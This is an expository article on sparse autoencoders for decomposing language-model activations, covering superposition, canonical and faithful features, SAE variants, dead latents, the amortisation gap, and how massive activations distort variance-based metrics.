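# Extracting features from neural network activations, and whether the result is canonical and faithful

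## What is decomposed, and what "canonical" and "faithful" mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A network passes long lists of unlabelled numbers from layer to layer, and researchers try to break those lists into parts, called features, that a person can understand one at a time. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each list from a few of them. An SAE always returns some set of features. Whether those features deserve trust depends on whether they are canonical, which roughly means that there is one correct set, and whether they are faithful to the network, a term that researchers use in at least three senses.

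### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Nearly all current language models are transformers: stacks of layers, each with an attention block that moves information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the places where one can read an activation. The residual stream is a running total to which every block adds its output. If r(i) is its value after layer i, then

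r(i) = r(i−1) + attn(i) + mlp(i),

where attn(i) and mlp(i) are the attention output and the MLP output of that layer, and r(0) is the vector that stands for the token itself. These vectors all have the same length. Inside the MLP sits another vector, the hidden activations, whose individual entries are the neurons.

Neurons look like the natural parts to study. Each one passes through its own nonlinear function, which distinguishes the neuron axes from any other set of axes for the hidden layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis. Rotating it and applying the opposite rotation to the weights that read from it would change its coordinates but not the model's behaviour.

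Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that one is active reveals little about the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the small language model it studies fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

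The case against neurons is weaker now than it was in 2023. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of its preference for the correct verb form in a test of subject-verb agreement. This set was about as small as one made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP output, which has no privileged basis, and circuits built from it were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the hidden neurons. However, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how easily one can tell apart the texts that activate different units. Neurons did about as well as learned features on the texts that activated them most strongly, but clearly worse on texts drawn from their whole range of activation. A neuron can therefore have a fairly clear meaning when it activates strongly and a confused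 mix of meanings when it activates weakly.

### Features as directions

If single neurons are the wrong parts, the next candidate is a direction: a fixed pattern across many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a weighted sum of such directions. In the notation of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*,

f(x) = z1(x)a1 + z2(x)a2 + ... + zM(x)aM.

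Here x is the input text and f(x) the activation. Each a is a direction that stays the same for all inputs, and each z measures how strongly one feature is present in x. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the features with nonzero z might include tennis, Novak Djokovic, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. Almost every other z, such as those for cats or algebraic geometry, would be zero, and this sparsity is part of the hypothesis.

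Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. An SAE's units are called latents. Each latent has a direction that it contributes to the reconstructed activation, and the full set of these directions is the SAE's dictionary. Researchers hope that latents correspond to features, but this needs evidence. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. For those features, the correspondence may fail in principle.

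The number of features, M, is probably far larger than the number of dimensions, d. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Overlap causes interference, because reading the activation along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. Elhage and colleagues showed when the benefit of representing more features outweighs this interference. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. When the features were always active, a network with a two-dimensional layer represented only the two most important. When the features were rarely active, the network represented more of them in overlapping directions, because rare features are seldom active together and a nonlinear function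 can filter out the small errors.

The number of features a layer can store depends on how they are read back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the claim that activations are weighted sums of features from the claim that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can recover each feature. Suppose at most k of M features are active at once. An elaborate nonlinear decoder can recover them from a layer whose width grows like k log(M/k). For linear probes, a width of order k² log M is enough and nearly necessary. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with width, so a network could realistically use superposition. They also show that the best vector for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it, and SAEs accordingly learn an encoder vector and a decoder direction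 for each latent.

Polysemantic neurons are nonetheless poor evidence of superposition on their own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that if two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

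The idea of sparse sums comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small edges at particular orientations. They described image patches of 16 by 16 pixels as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns, chosen to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading the weight over many patterns at once. The learned patterns were small oriented edges, similar to those the cells respond to. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, had not produced such patterns. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covered the case with more patterns than input dimensions. SAEs apply the same approach to activations and rely on the same central assumption, that the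 data are sparse sums of something.

### One point, several descriptions

A small example shows why the decomposition is not a matter of simply looking. Take three directions of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (−0.5, 0.87), a3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose the activation is the point (0.5, 0.87). It equals a1 + a2, but it also equals −a3 and 2a1 + 2a2 + a3. Because the three directions sum to zero, adding any multiple t of all three leaves the point unchanged, so every combination (1 + t)a1 + (1 + t)a2 + t·a3 describes it exactly. Choosing a single combination requires a further constraint.

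| Constraint on the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact, nothing else | infinitely many answers |
| Exact, no negative weights | still infinitely many, including a1 + a2 and 2a1 + 2a2 + a3 |
| Exact, as few directions as possible, either sign | −a3 |
| Exact, as few directions as possible, no negative weights | a1 + a2 |
| One direction only, no negative weights | a tie between 0.5a1 and 0.5a2, each with a large error |

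Most SAEs allow only nonnegative weights and favour few active latents, so here they give a1 + a2. That is correct if the network encoded features 1 and 2 there, but wrong if it stores some feature as the negative of a3. We can't tell which is true from this point alone. A sparse description is provably unique under some conditions, but those conditions concern a whole collection of activations and how features combine across it.

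With the same three directions, features become harder to recover as more of them are active. Shi and colleagues consider a simple decoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero. When one feature is active with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the decoder recovers it perfectly. For the point above, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the decoder finds the correct pair but at half strength. When all three features are equally active, the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

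To compare directions from different dictionaries, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones; for a1 and a2 it is −0.5. A common rule counts two latents as matched if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity close to zero, so such a match is very unlikely to be luck. But matched directions can still be about 45 degrees apart, which is far from identical. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure when each latent fires, so two latents with similar directions can respond to different texts.

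### Canonical

Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description imposed afterwards, and did not take a side. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, made the question testable. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of the set), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no unit divides into simpler units).

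They use coloured shapes to illustrate the difficulty. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents can give one to each colour and one to each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary with nine latents can give one to each combination, so a blue square activates only one. A training objective that rewards sparsity therefore favours the nine combinations, although the six simpler latents are closer to what the network represents.

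The nine-latent dictionary is complete because it covers every coloured shape. It is not atomic, since "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square", and it is not unique, since the six-latent dictionary describes the same inputs. Atomic units can also form a set that is neither unique nor complete. Suppose the dictionary has room for only three latents and all the colours and shapes are equally common. One training run might keep red, blue and circle, and another green, square and triangle. None of these latents divides any further, but each run omits half the features and the two runs share none.

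A decomposition can be unique without being complete or separating things into their simplest parts. In an illustration from Peng and colleagues, someone looks out of the same window every day and sees a tree beside a sidewalk. Anyone allowed only one word for this view would coin the same one, "sidewalktree". That vocabulary is unique, but its only word is a compound, and it has no way to mention a passing dog. Principal component analysis is a more practical example. As long as no two components have equal variance, it gives the same directions every time (up to sign), and together they span the data. The directions are therefore unique and complete, but they are usually mixtures of features.

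Agreement between two SAEs is thus evidence of uniqueness but little evidence of atomicity. Uniqueness also depends on which choices are varied. For example, a method might give the same dictionary for every random starting point but a different one for every dictionary size. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. Peng and colleagues argue that they may exist, and that larger SAEs recover more of them.

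### Faithful

A decomposition is faithful to the activations if the weighted sum of its directions is close to the original vector. The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. A decomposition is faithful to the model's output if replacing the original vector with the rebuilt one leaves the model's predictions nearly unchanged. Arora and colleagues use this second sense when they report the faithfulness of a set of neurons on one task. They measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains when every other neuron is held at its average value.

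A reconstruction that is closer to the original activations does not always preserve the model's output better, because later layers ignore some parts of an activation and are sensitive to others. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, with a cruder substitute that kept only the MLP's most active neurons and passed the result through one trained linear map. The substitute reproduced the model's predictions better but left substantially more of the variance unexplained. Some of what the transcoders captured evidently made little difference to the model's behaviour.

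Neither test can distinguish a1 + a2 from −a3 in the example above, because they are the same vector. Both have zero error and would have the same effect on any later layer. The two descriptions differ in what they imply about how the network produced that vector and how it would respond if the input changed. Choosing between them requires a test of mechanistic faithfulness, which is agreement with the way the network computes its output. Shi and colleagues set a demanding standard for it, requiring an account to correctly predict the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

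Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can follow different steps and return the same sorted list. He demonstrates it with a small model that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, handling every number separately. He trained a transcoder to imitate this model on random inputs mixed with repeats of one input, which had 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a latent that activated specifically on the repeated input and produced the whole answer at once. This reduced the number of active latents for that input from three to one, but the original model doesn't treat that input differently from any other.

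Suppose the memorising latent adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result into the first three places, or writes nothing if the result is negative. On the input that kept recurring in training, it computes 3 − 2 = 1 and returns (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first number is lowered to 0.9, the true model returns (0.9, 1, 1). The latent, if it is still the only one active, computes 2.9 − 2 = 0.9 and returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), so changing one input number wrongly changes the other two outputs.

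## How sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary

To train an SAE, researchers run a trained language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after layer 12. They then adjust the SAE until it rebuilds those activations well from a few latents at a time. The language model doesn't change. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three Qwen3 models, using educational web pages in batches of 20,480 tokens.

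### One training step

Let h be an activation. The SAE computes

p = W(h − c) + b
z = σ(p)
ĥ = Dz + c.

The rows of W are the encoder vectors, one per latent, and the columns of D are the decoder directions that make up the dictionary. The entries of p, called pre-activations, measure how well h lines up with each encoder vector. The nonlinear function σ sets most of them to zero, which leaves the latents' values z. The biases b and c are learned offsets, and some versions don't subtract c before encoding. In the general form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give, training minimises the loss

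L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z) + αL_aux.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, S penalises codes that are not sparse, and L_aux keeps latents in use. The coefficients λ and α weight the last two terms. In the original design, σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and S is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in z. That design has no auxiliary term.

The three directions from the previous section can serve as a starting dictionary: a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and a3 = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the encoder uses the same three vectors, both biases stay at zero, and the activation is h = a1 + a2 = (0.5, 0.87).

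1. Encode. As before, the dot products are p = (0.5, 0.5, −1).
2. Apply the nonlinearity. ReLU turns −1 into 0, so z = (0.5, 0.5, 0).
3. Decode. Half of a1 plus half of a2 is ĥ = (0.25, 0.43).
4. Compute the loss. The error e = h − ĥ is (0.25, 0.43), with a squared length of 0.25. The L1 norm of z is 1, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35.
5. Update. Gradient descent moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, each active decoder direction gains 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × e, so a1 becomes (1.025, 0.043) and a2 becomes (−0.475, 0.909). The two active encoder vectors each gain 0.04h. The third latent was inactive and stays as it was.
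6. Renormalise. The first two decoder directions now have length 1.026. Dividing by it gives (0.999, 0.042) and (−0.463, 0.886).

On a second pass, the same activation gives z = (0.54, 0.54, 0) and a loss of about 0.29. Real training averages the gradient over a whole batch and changes the parameters far more slowly. For example, He and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002.

If decoder directions could have any length, training could lower the SAE's loss without making the code any sparser. Doubling the length of every direction and halving the values would give the same reconstruction with half the L1 penalty. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the length of every direction at 1 to prevent this.

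If the network did encode features 1 and 2 in this example, the starting dictionary was already correct, and the update made it worse by turning a1 and a2 about 2.4 degrees towards each other. The values in z were too low, and gradient descent compensated partly by changing the directions. Tokens with only one of the two features would pull the directions back, so the outcome depends on how often the features occur together. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe more generally how errors in the code distort the dictionary and how a poor dictionary limits how good the code can be.

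### Ways to enforce sparsity

Most SAE variants change σ, S or both. The table applies five of them to the same pre-activations, for three latents on two tokens.

| Variant | Token A: 1.2, 0.7, 0.5 | Token B: 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a bias of −0.4 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Gated, with a gate bias of −0.4 | 1.2, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 0.4 | 1.2, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
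| TopK, with k = 2 | 1.2, 0.7, 0 | 0.9, 0.2, 0 |
| BatchTopK, with k = 2 | 1.2, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.9, 0, 0 |

The ReLU design uses zᵢ = max(0, pᵢ) and an L1 penalty. Its main fault is shrinkage, which makes features come out weaker than they are. Suppose an activation is a single feature of strength s along a direction of length 1. The loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.95, and one weaker than 0.05 disappears. Statisticians have known this effect since the 1990s from the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. Shi and colleagues note that the objective couples the decision to activate a latent with the magnitude used in the reconstruction. The bias also shrinks values. A bias of −0.4 stops weak, probably spurious pre-activations from firing, as on token B, but it also subtracts 0.4 from every value that survives.

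Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, compute the two things separately. One set of pre-activations g determines which latents fire, and another set m supplies their values:

zᵢ = max(0, mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of g, so it no longer pushes the values down. The on-off rule passes no gradient back to g, so training adds a second reconstruction error, computed from the positive part of g with a frozen copy of the decoder. The two encoder vectors of each latent point the same way and differ only in length, which saves parameters.

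JumpReLU, from the same group, gets a similar result with one encoder and a learned threshold θᵢ for each latent:

zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty is the number of active latents, whose average over tokens is called L0. It doesn't depend on how large their values are, so there is no incentive to shrink them. The thresholds are hard to learn because a tiny change in θᵢ usually alters neither the output nor the count, which makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere. He and colleagues replace this gradient with an estimate based on pre-activations within a narrow band around the threshold. The width of the band is another hyperparameter.

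TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest pre-activations, setting the rest to zero. The researcher can then choose L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. But every token gets the same number of latents, however complicated its content is. In the table, token A loses its third latent, at 0.5, while token B keeps a doubtful one at 0.2. BatchTopK keeps the nk largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens, so k is only an average. A token's code should not depend on which other tokens are in its batch, so after training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. The BatchTopK SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents.

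Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were almost equally good at detecting the true features. Fixing shrinkage did not always produce better directions, though. When each feature's strength varied greatly between activations, the older L1 design, which causes shrinkage, recovered the directions best.

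### Dead latents

A latent that never fires receives no gradient through ReLU or any of its replacements, so training on the basic loss cannot revive it. According to Shi and colleagues, these dead latents can make up 90% of a large dictionary.

One remedy for dead latents is to reset them during training. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, checks every 1,000 steps for latents that have fired on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 samples. He points each of them at the largest reconstruction error in the current batch, so that it starts by capturing something the SAE reconstructs poorly. O'Neill and colleagues instead reset dead latents to random directions every 15,000 steps, and 11% of their SAE's latents were still dead at the end of training.

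The auxiliary loss works continuously. It takes the current error e = h − ĥ and has the dead latents try to reconstruct it. If ê is the reconstruction from those dead latents with the largest pre-activations, then

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖².

This loss gives dead latents a gradient towards reconstructing what the live ones miss, without changing the SAE's output. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations with a recipe that included this loss. Only 7% of the latents were dead, which shows only that most of the dictionary was in use.

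### The amortisation gap

Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input. An SAE's encoder is instead a learned function that returns a code in one pass. This is called amortised inference because the optimisation is done once, during training. The encoder's code may be worse than the best code for the same dictionary, and the amortisation gap is the loss of the first minus the loss of the second. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

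With the original three directions in both encoder and decoder, the activation h = a1 + 0.5a2 = (0.75, 0.43) gives pre-activations of 0.75, 0 and −0.75. Feature 2 is present at half strength, but its pre-activation is 0 because its negative overlap with feature 1 cancels it exactly. The code is (0.75, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.19. The best code, (1, 0.5, 0), has no error.

Better encoder vectors can't fix this for every input. Latent 1 should equal 1 for both a1 and a1 + a2, so adding a2 must leave its pre-activation unchanged, and the same is true of a3. But every point in the plane is a combination of a2 and a3, so the pre-activation would have to be the same for all inputs, and latent 1 would equal 1 even when only feature 2 was present. O'Neill and colleagues prove the general case by counting dimensions. A perfect encoder for N features would need N independent pre-activations,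 but the output of a linear map from an M-dimensional activation has at most M, and in superposition M is less than N.

This worst-case theorem proves that a one-pass encoder fails on some sparse codes, but it does not establish how often. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that such an encoder can succeed with high probability on typical random codes, provided it starts close to the true dictionary.

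Vafaii and colleagues prove a related limit for noisy activations whose features switch on and off independently. If a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single projection of the activation can give the exact probability that the feature is on. They compare the problem to working out whether rain or a sprinkler made the grass wet. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass looks the same. The weight of one clue depends on the others, and a fixed projection can't capture this in general. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU, weight-sharing Gated and fixed-threshold BatchTopK SAEs. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, where whether a latent fires depends on all the other pre-activations, but this dependence doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the example above, TopK with k = 2 would select latent 2 and still give it the value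 0.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They trained encoders directly on the true codes, without using a dictionary. The correlation with those codes was about 0.1 higher for an encoder with a wide hidden layer than for the standard encoder. They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small. The encoder with a hidden layer had a slightly lower error than the standard SAE (0.055 against 0.061, as a share of the activations' size) with fewer active latents. Its latents were also easier to describe. Descriptions written by a language model predicted where a latent would fire with a median score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the SAE.

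### Iterative solvers

The alternative is to keep the dictionary and search for a code afresh for each activation. Matching pursuit does this greedily. It starts with the residual r equal to h, picks the direction dᵢ with the largest dot product with r, adds that dot product to zᵢ, and subtracts the explained part:

r ← r − (dᵢ · r)dᵢ.

For h = (0.75, 0.43), the first pick is a1 with a value of 0.75, leaving r = (0, 0.43). Subtracting a1's contribution raises the dot product with a2 from 0 to 0.375, so the second pick is a2, the feature the encoder missed. The squared error falls to 0.047, and two more steps along the same directions bring it to 0.003. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen values together after each pick and reaches the exact code here in two steps. Gradient pursuit approximates that refit with less computation by moving the chosen values one step down the gradient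 of the error. A Google DeepMind team applied gradient pursuit to the dictionaries of trained SAEs in 2024.

Such searches are slow. Mendoza-Smith found that orthogonal matching pursuit processed 13,000 tokens per second, against 1.8 million for the encoder. It cut the reconstruction error by 15 to 25% on his dictionaries, whose directions each have only a few nonzero entries. On conventional dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions, the search barely helped preserve the model's predictions. This fits the theory that the gap between the encoder and the search comes from having more directions than dimensions.

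Researchers can also use the search during training, so that the dictionary adapts to it. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built a matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) with no encoder matrix. On four vision models, it explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Users can also run more steps after training without increasing the error, whereas a TopK SAE may get worse when k changes. Costa and colleagues designed MP-SAE for hierarchical features, in which specific concepts sit under general ones, and don't present it as better for all purposes.

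On language models, the better reconstruction of matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) has not led to better features. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compared MP-SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with about 32,000 latents in each. The MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better and had no dead latents, but small sets of their latents were worse at identifying known concepts. They also had more feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. The slower MP-SAEs took about 24 hours to train, compared with roughly 2 for an ordinary SAE.

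Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a likely reason in their artificial data. As they put the same features into fewer dimensions, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less well. A flexible search can exploit accidental overlaps between directions, reducing the error with latents unrelated to the input. The standard encoder's weakness may therefore be partly useful, because it prevents the encoder from using some of these unrelated latents.

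Iterative methods can still work well. BeFOND, by Vafaii and colleagues, treats each latent as on or off and repeatedly revises the probability of each, lowering it when overlapping latents already account for the evidence. It also changes how the dictionary learns. Under ordinary gradient descent, a feature present on one token in 10,000 contributes on average a ten-thousandth as much to the update as a feature present on every token, and BeFOND corrects for this. With 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B, single BeFOND latents identified known concepts with 78.9% accuracy after 50 million training tokens, while the published Gemma Scope SAE of the same size reached 77.4% after 8 billion. Another iterative method with a conventional learning rule reached 75.1%, so repeated inference alone doesn't explain the gain. Vafaii and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues in which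 iterative inference on an SAE's existing dictionary failed to close the gap in feature recovery. Both results suggest that the dictionary limits performance at least as much as the encoder does.

### From the first dictionaries to the suites of 2026

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues trained them on a one-layer transformer. SAEs grew quickly in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues reached 16 million on GPT-4. Neither of those models is open. The same year, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, the first large public suite, with JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 models.

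Gemma Scope remains a common point of comparison. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Vafaii and colleagues used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 to 524,288 latents, or about 7 to 228 per residual stream dimension. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), its SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and every layer has one version with a low L0 and one with a high L0. For Gemma 3 27B, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents.

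Llama Scope has SAEs for each layer and sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope does the same for Qwen3 models. He et al. have announced another suite for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 1.7B model. For much larger models, the compute needed to train SAEs is the obstacle. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* avoids most of this compute by building the dictionary from actual activations. It adds an activation whenever matching pursuit on the existing entries reconstructs it with too large an error. This takes about 1% of the time of training an SAE, which made it practical to build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B.

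## Faithfulness to the activations and to the model's output

Measures of faithfulness to the activations and measures of faithfulness to the output can disagree, and each kind misses some large errors.

### Error in the activations

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over many tokens. Later layers tend to have larger activations, so, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) points out, MSE varies substantially between layers and between models of different sizes. FVU corrects for this difference in scale:

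FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here E is the average over tokens and h̄ is the mean activation. An SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly has an FVU of 0, and one that always returns the mean has an FVU of 1. Explained variance is 1 − FVU.

An SAE can usually reduce its error by activating more latents, so an FVU is hard to interpret without the corresponding L0. Researchers therefore train SAEs at several sparsity levels and plot error against L0. If one design's curve lies below another's for the same dictionary size, that design reconstructs activations better at every level of sparsity.

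An SAE can explain most of the variance in activations without finding the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial activations with 3,200 known features. A BatchTopK SAE explained 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features in the same test, so it was possible to recover them.

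### When one direction dominates

FVU is an average over directions, weighted by how much the activations vary along each one. If a single direction has most of the variance, the score mainly reflects how well the SAE rebuilds that direction.

In many transformers, a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions. These massive activations can be nearly the same whatever the text, and they help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. Delisle and Tan (2026) examined ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most.

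If w is PC1's share of the variance, the total FVU splits into two parts:

FVU = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(rest).

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost exactly, so the first part is close to zero, which leaves

FVU(rest) ≈ FVU / (1 − w).

Suppose PC1 accounts for 90% of the variance (w = 0.9) and the total FVU is 0.05. The FVU outside PC1 is then about 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, so an SAE that explains 95% of the total variance leaves half of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% for the TopK SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

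PC1 also distorts attempts to find the most important latents. Delisle and Tan set one latent at a time to zero, ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose, and checked whether the top 50 had matches in SAEs that started from other random seeds. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Important latents should instead recur more often than others, since the model and data should determine them more strongly.

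| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Top 50 with a match | Top 50 with a match after removing PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.33 | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.14 | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.26 | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.009 | 0.23 | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.21 | 87% | 93.5% |
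| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.22 | 92% | 94.5% |

The top latents fail to recur because an SAE can reconstruct a single direction in many ways. Let v be the PC1 direction and u a direction perpendicular to it. One latent along v could reconstruct v alone. Two latents with directions 0.2v + 0.98u and 0.2v − 0.98u can also reconstruct it if each has a value of 2.5, because the u parts cancel. TopK training doesn't favor the single latent as long as both solutions fit within the budget of active latents. Another training run might replace u with a direction perpendicular to both u and v. Its two latents would have a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the first pair, even though both runs reconstruct v exactly.

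Such latents also look more important than they are. Removing one of the pair leaves the other's u component uncancelled and gives a squared error of 6.25, while removing both gives an error of only 1. The same cancellation occurs in real SAEs. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent that lay outside PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This still caused 88 to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent. In each dictionary, between 38 and 106 latents, about 1% of the live ones, jointly reconstructed PC1.

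An L1 penalty favours the single latent, because the pair's values total 5 and the single latent's value is 1. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and error changed by less than 1%. With the older ReLU and L1 design, the share was at least 95% in every model they compared. Newer designs dropped the L1 penalty on latent values to avoid shrinkage, which also removed its bias towards simple solutions.

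A more direct remedy is to subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. This produced the matches in the table's last column. It also reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5% in the other models. For an existing SAE, leaving latents that partly align with PC1 out of the ranking gives similar match rates. This filtering matters when researchers use the ranking to choose latents for an intervention. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan tried to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 latents. This never worked with the original ranking but worked in 32% of cases with the filtered one.

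The problem is smaller in some published SAEs than in others. The FVU outside PC1 was about twice the total FVU for Gemma Scope 2, but only 2 to 5% higher for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For Qwen-Scope, it was about 99 times the total, but the gap nearly disappeared when Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, as Qwen-Scope's developers had done during training. In Pythia-1.4B's final layer, PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents had matches without any correction.

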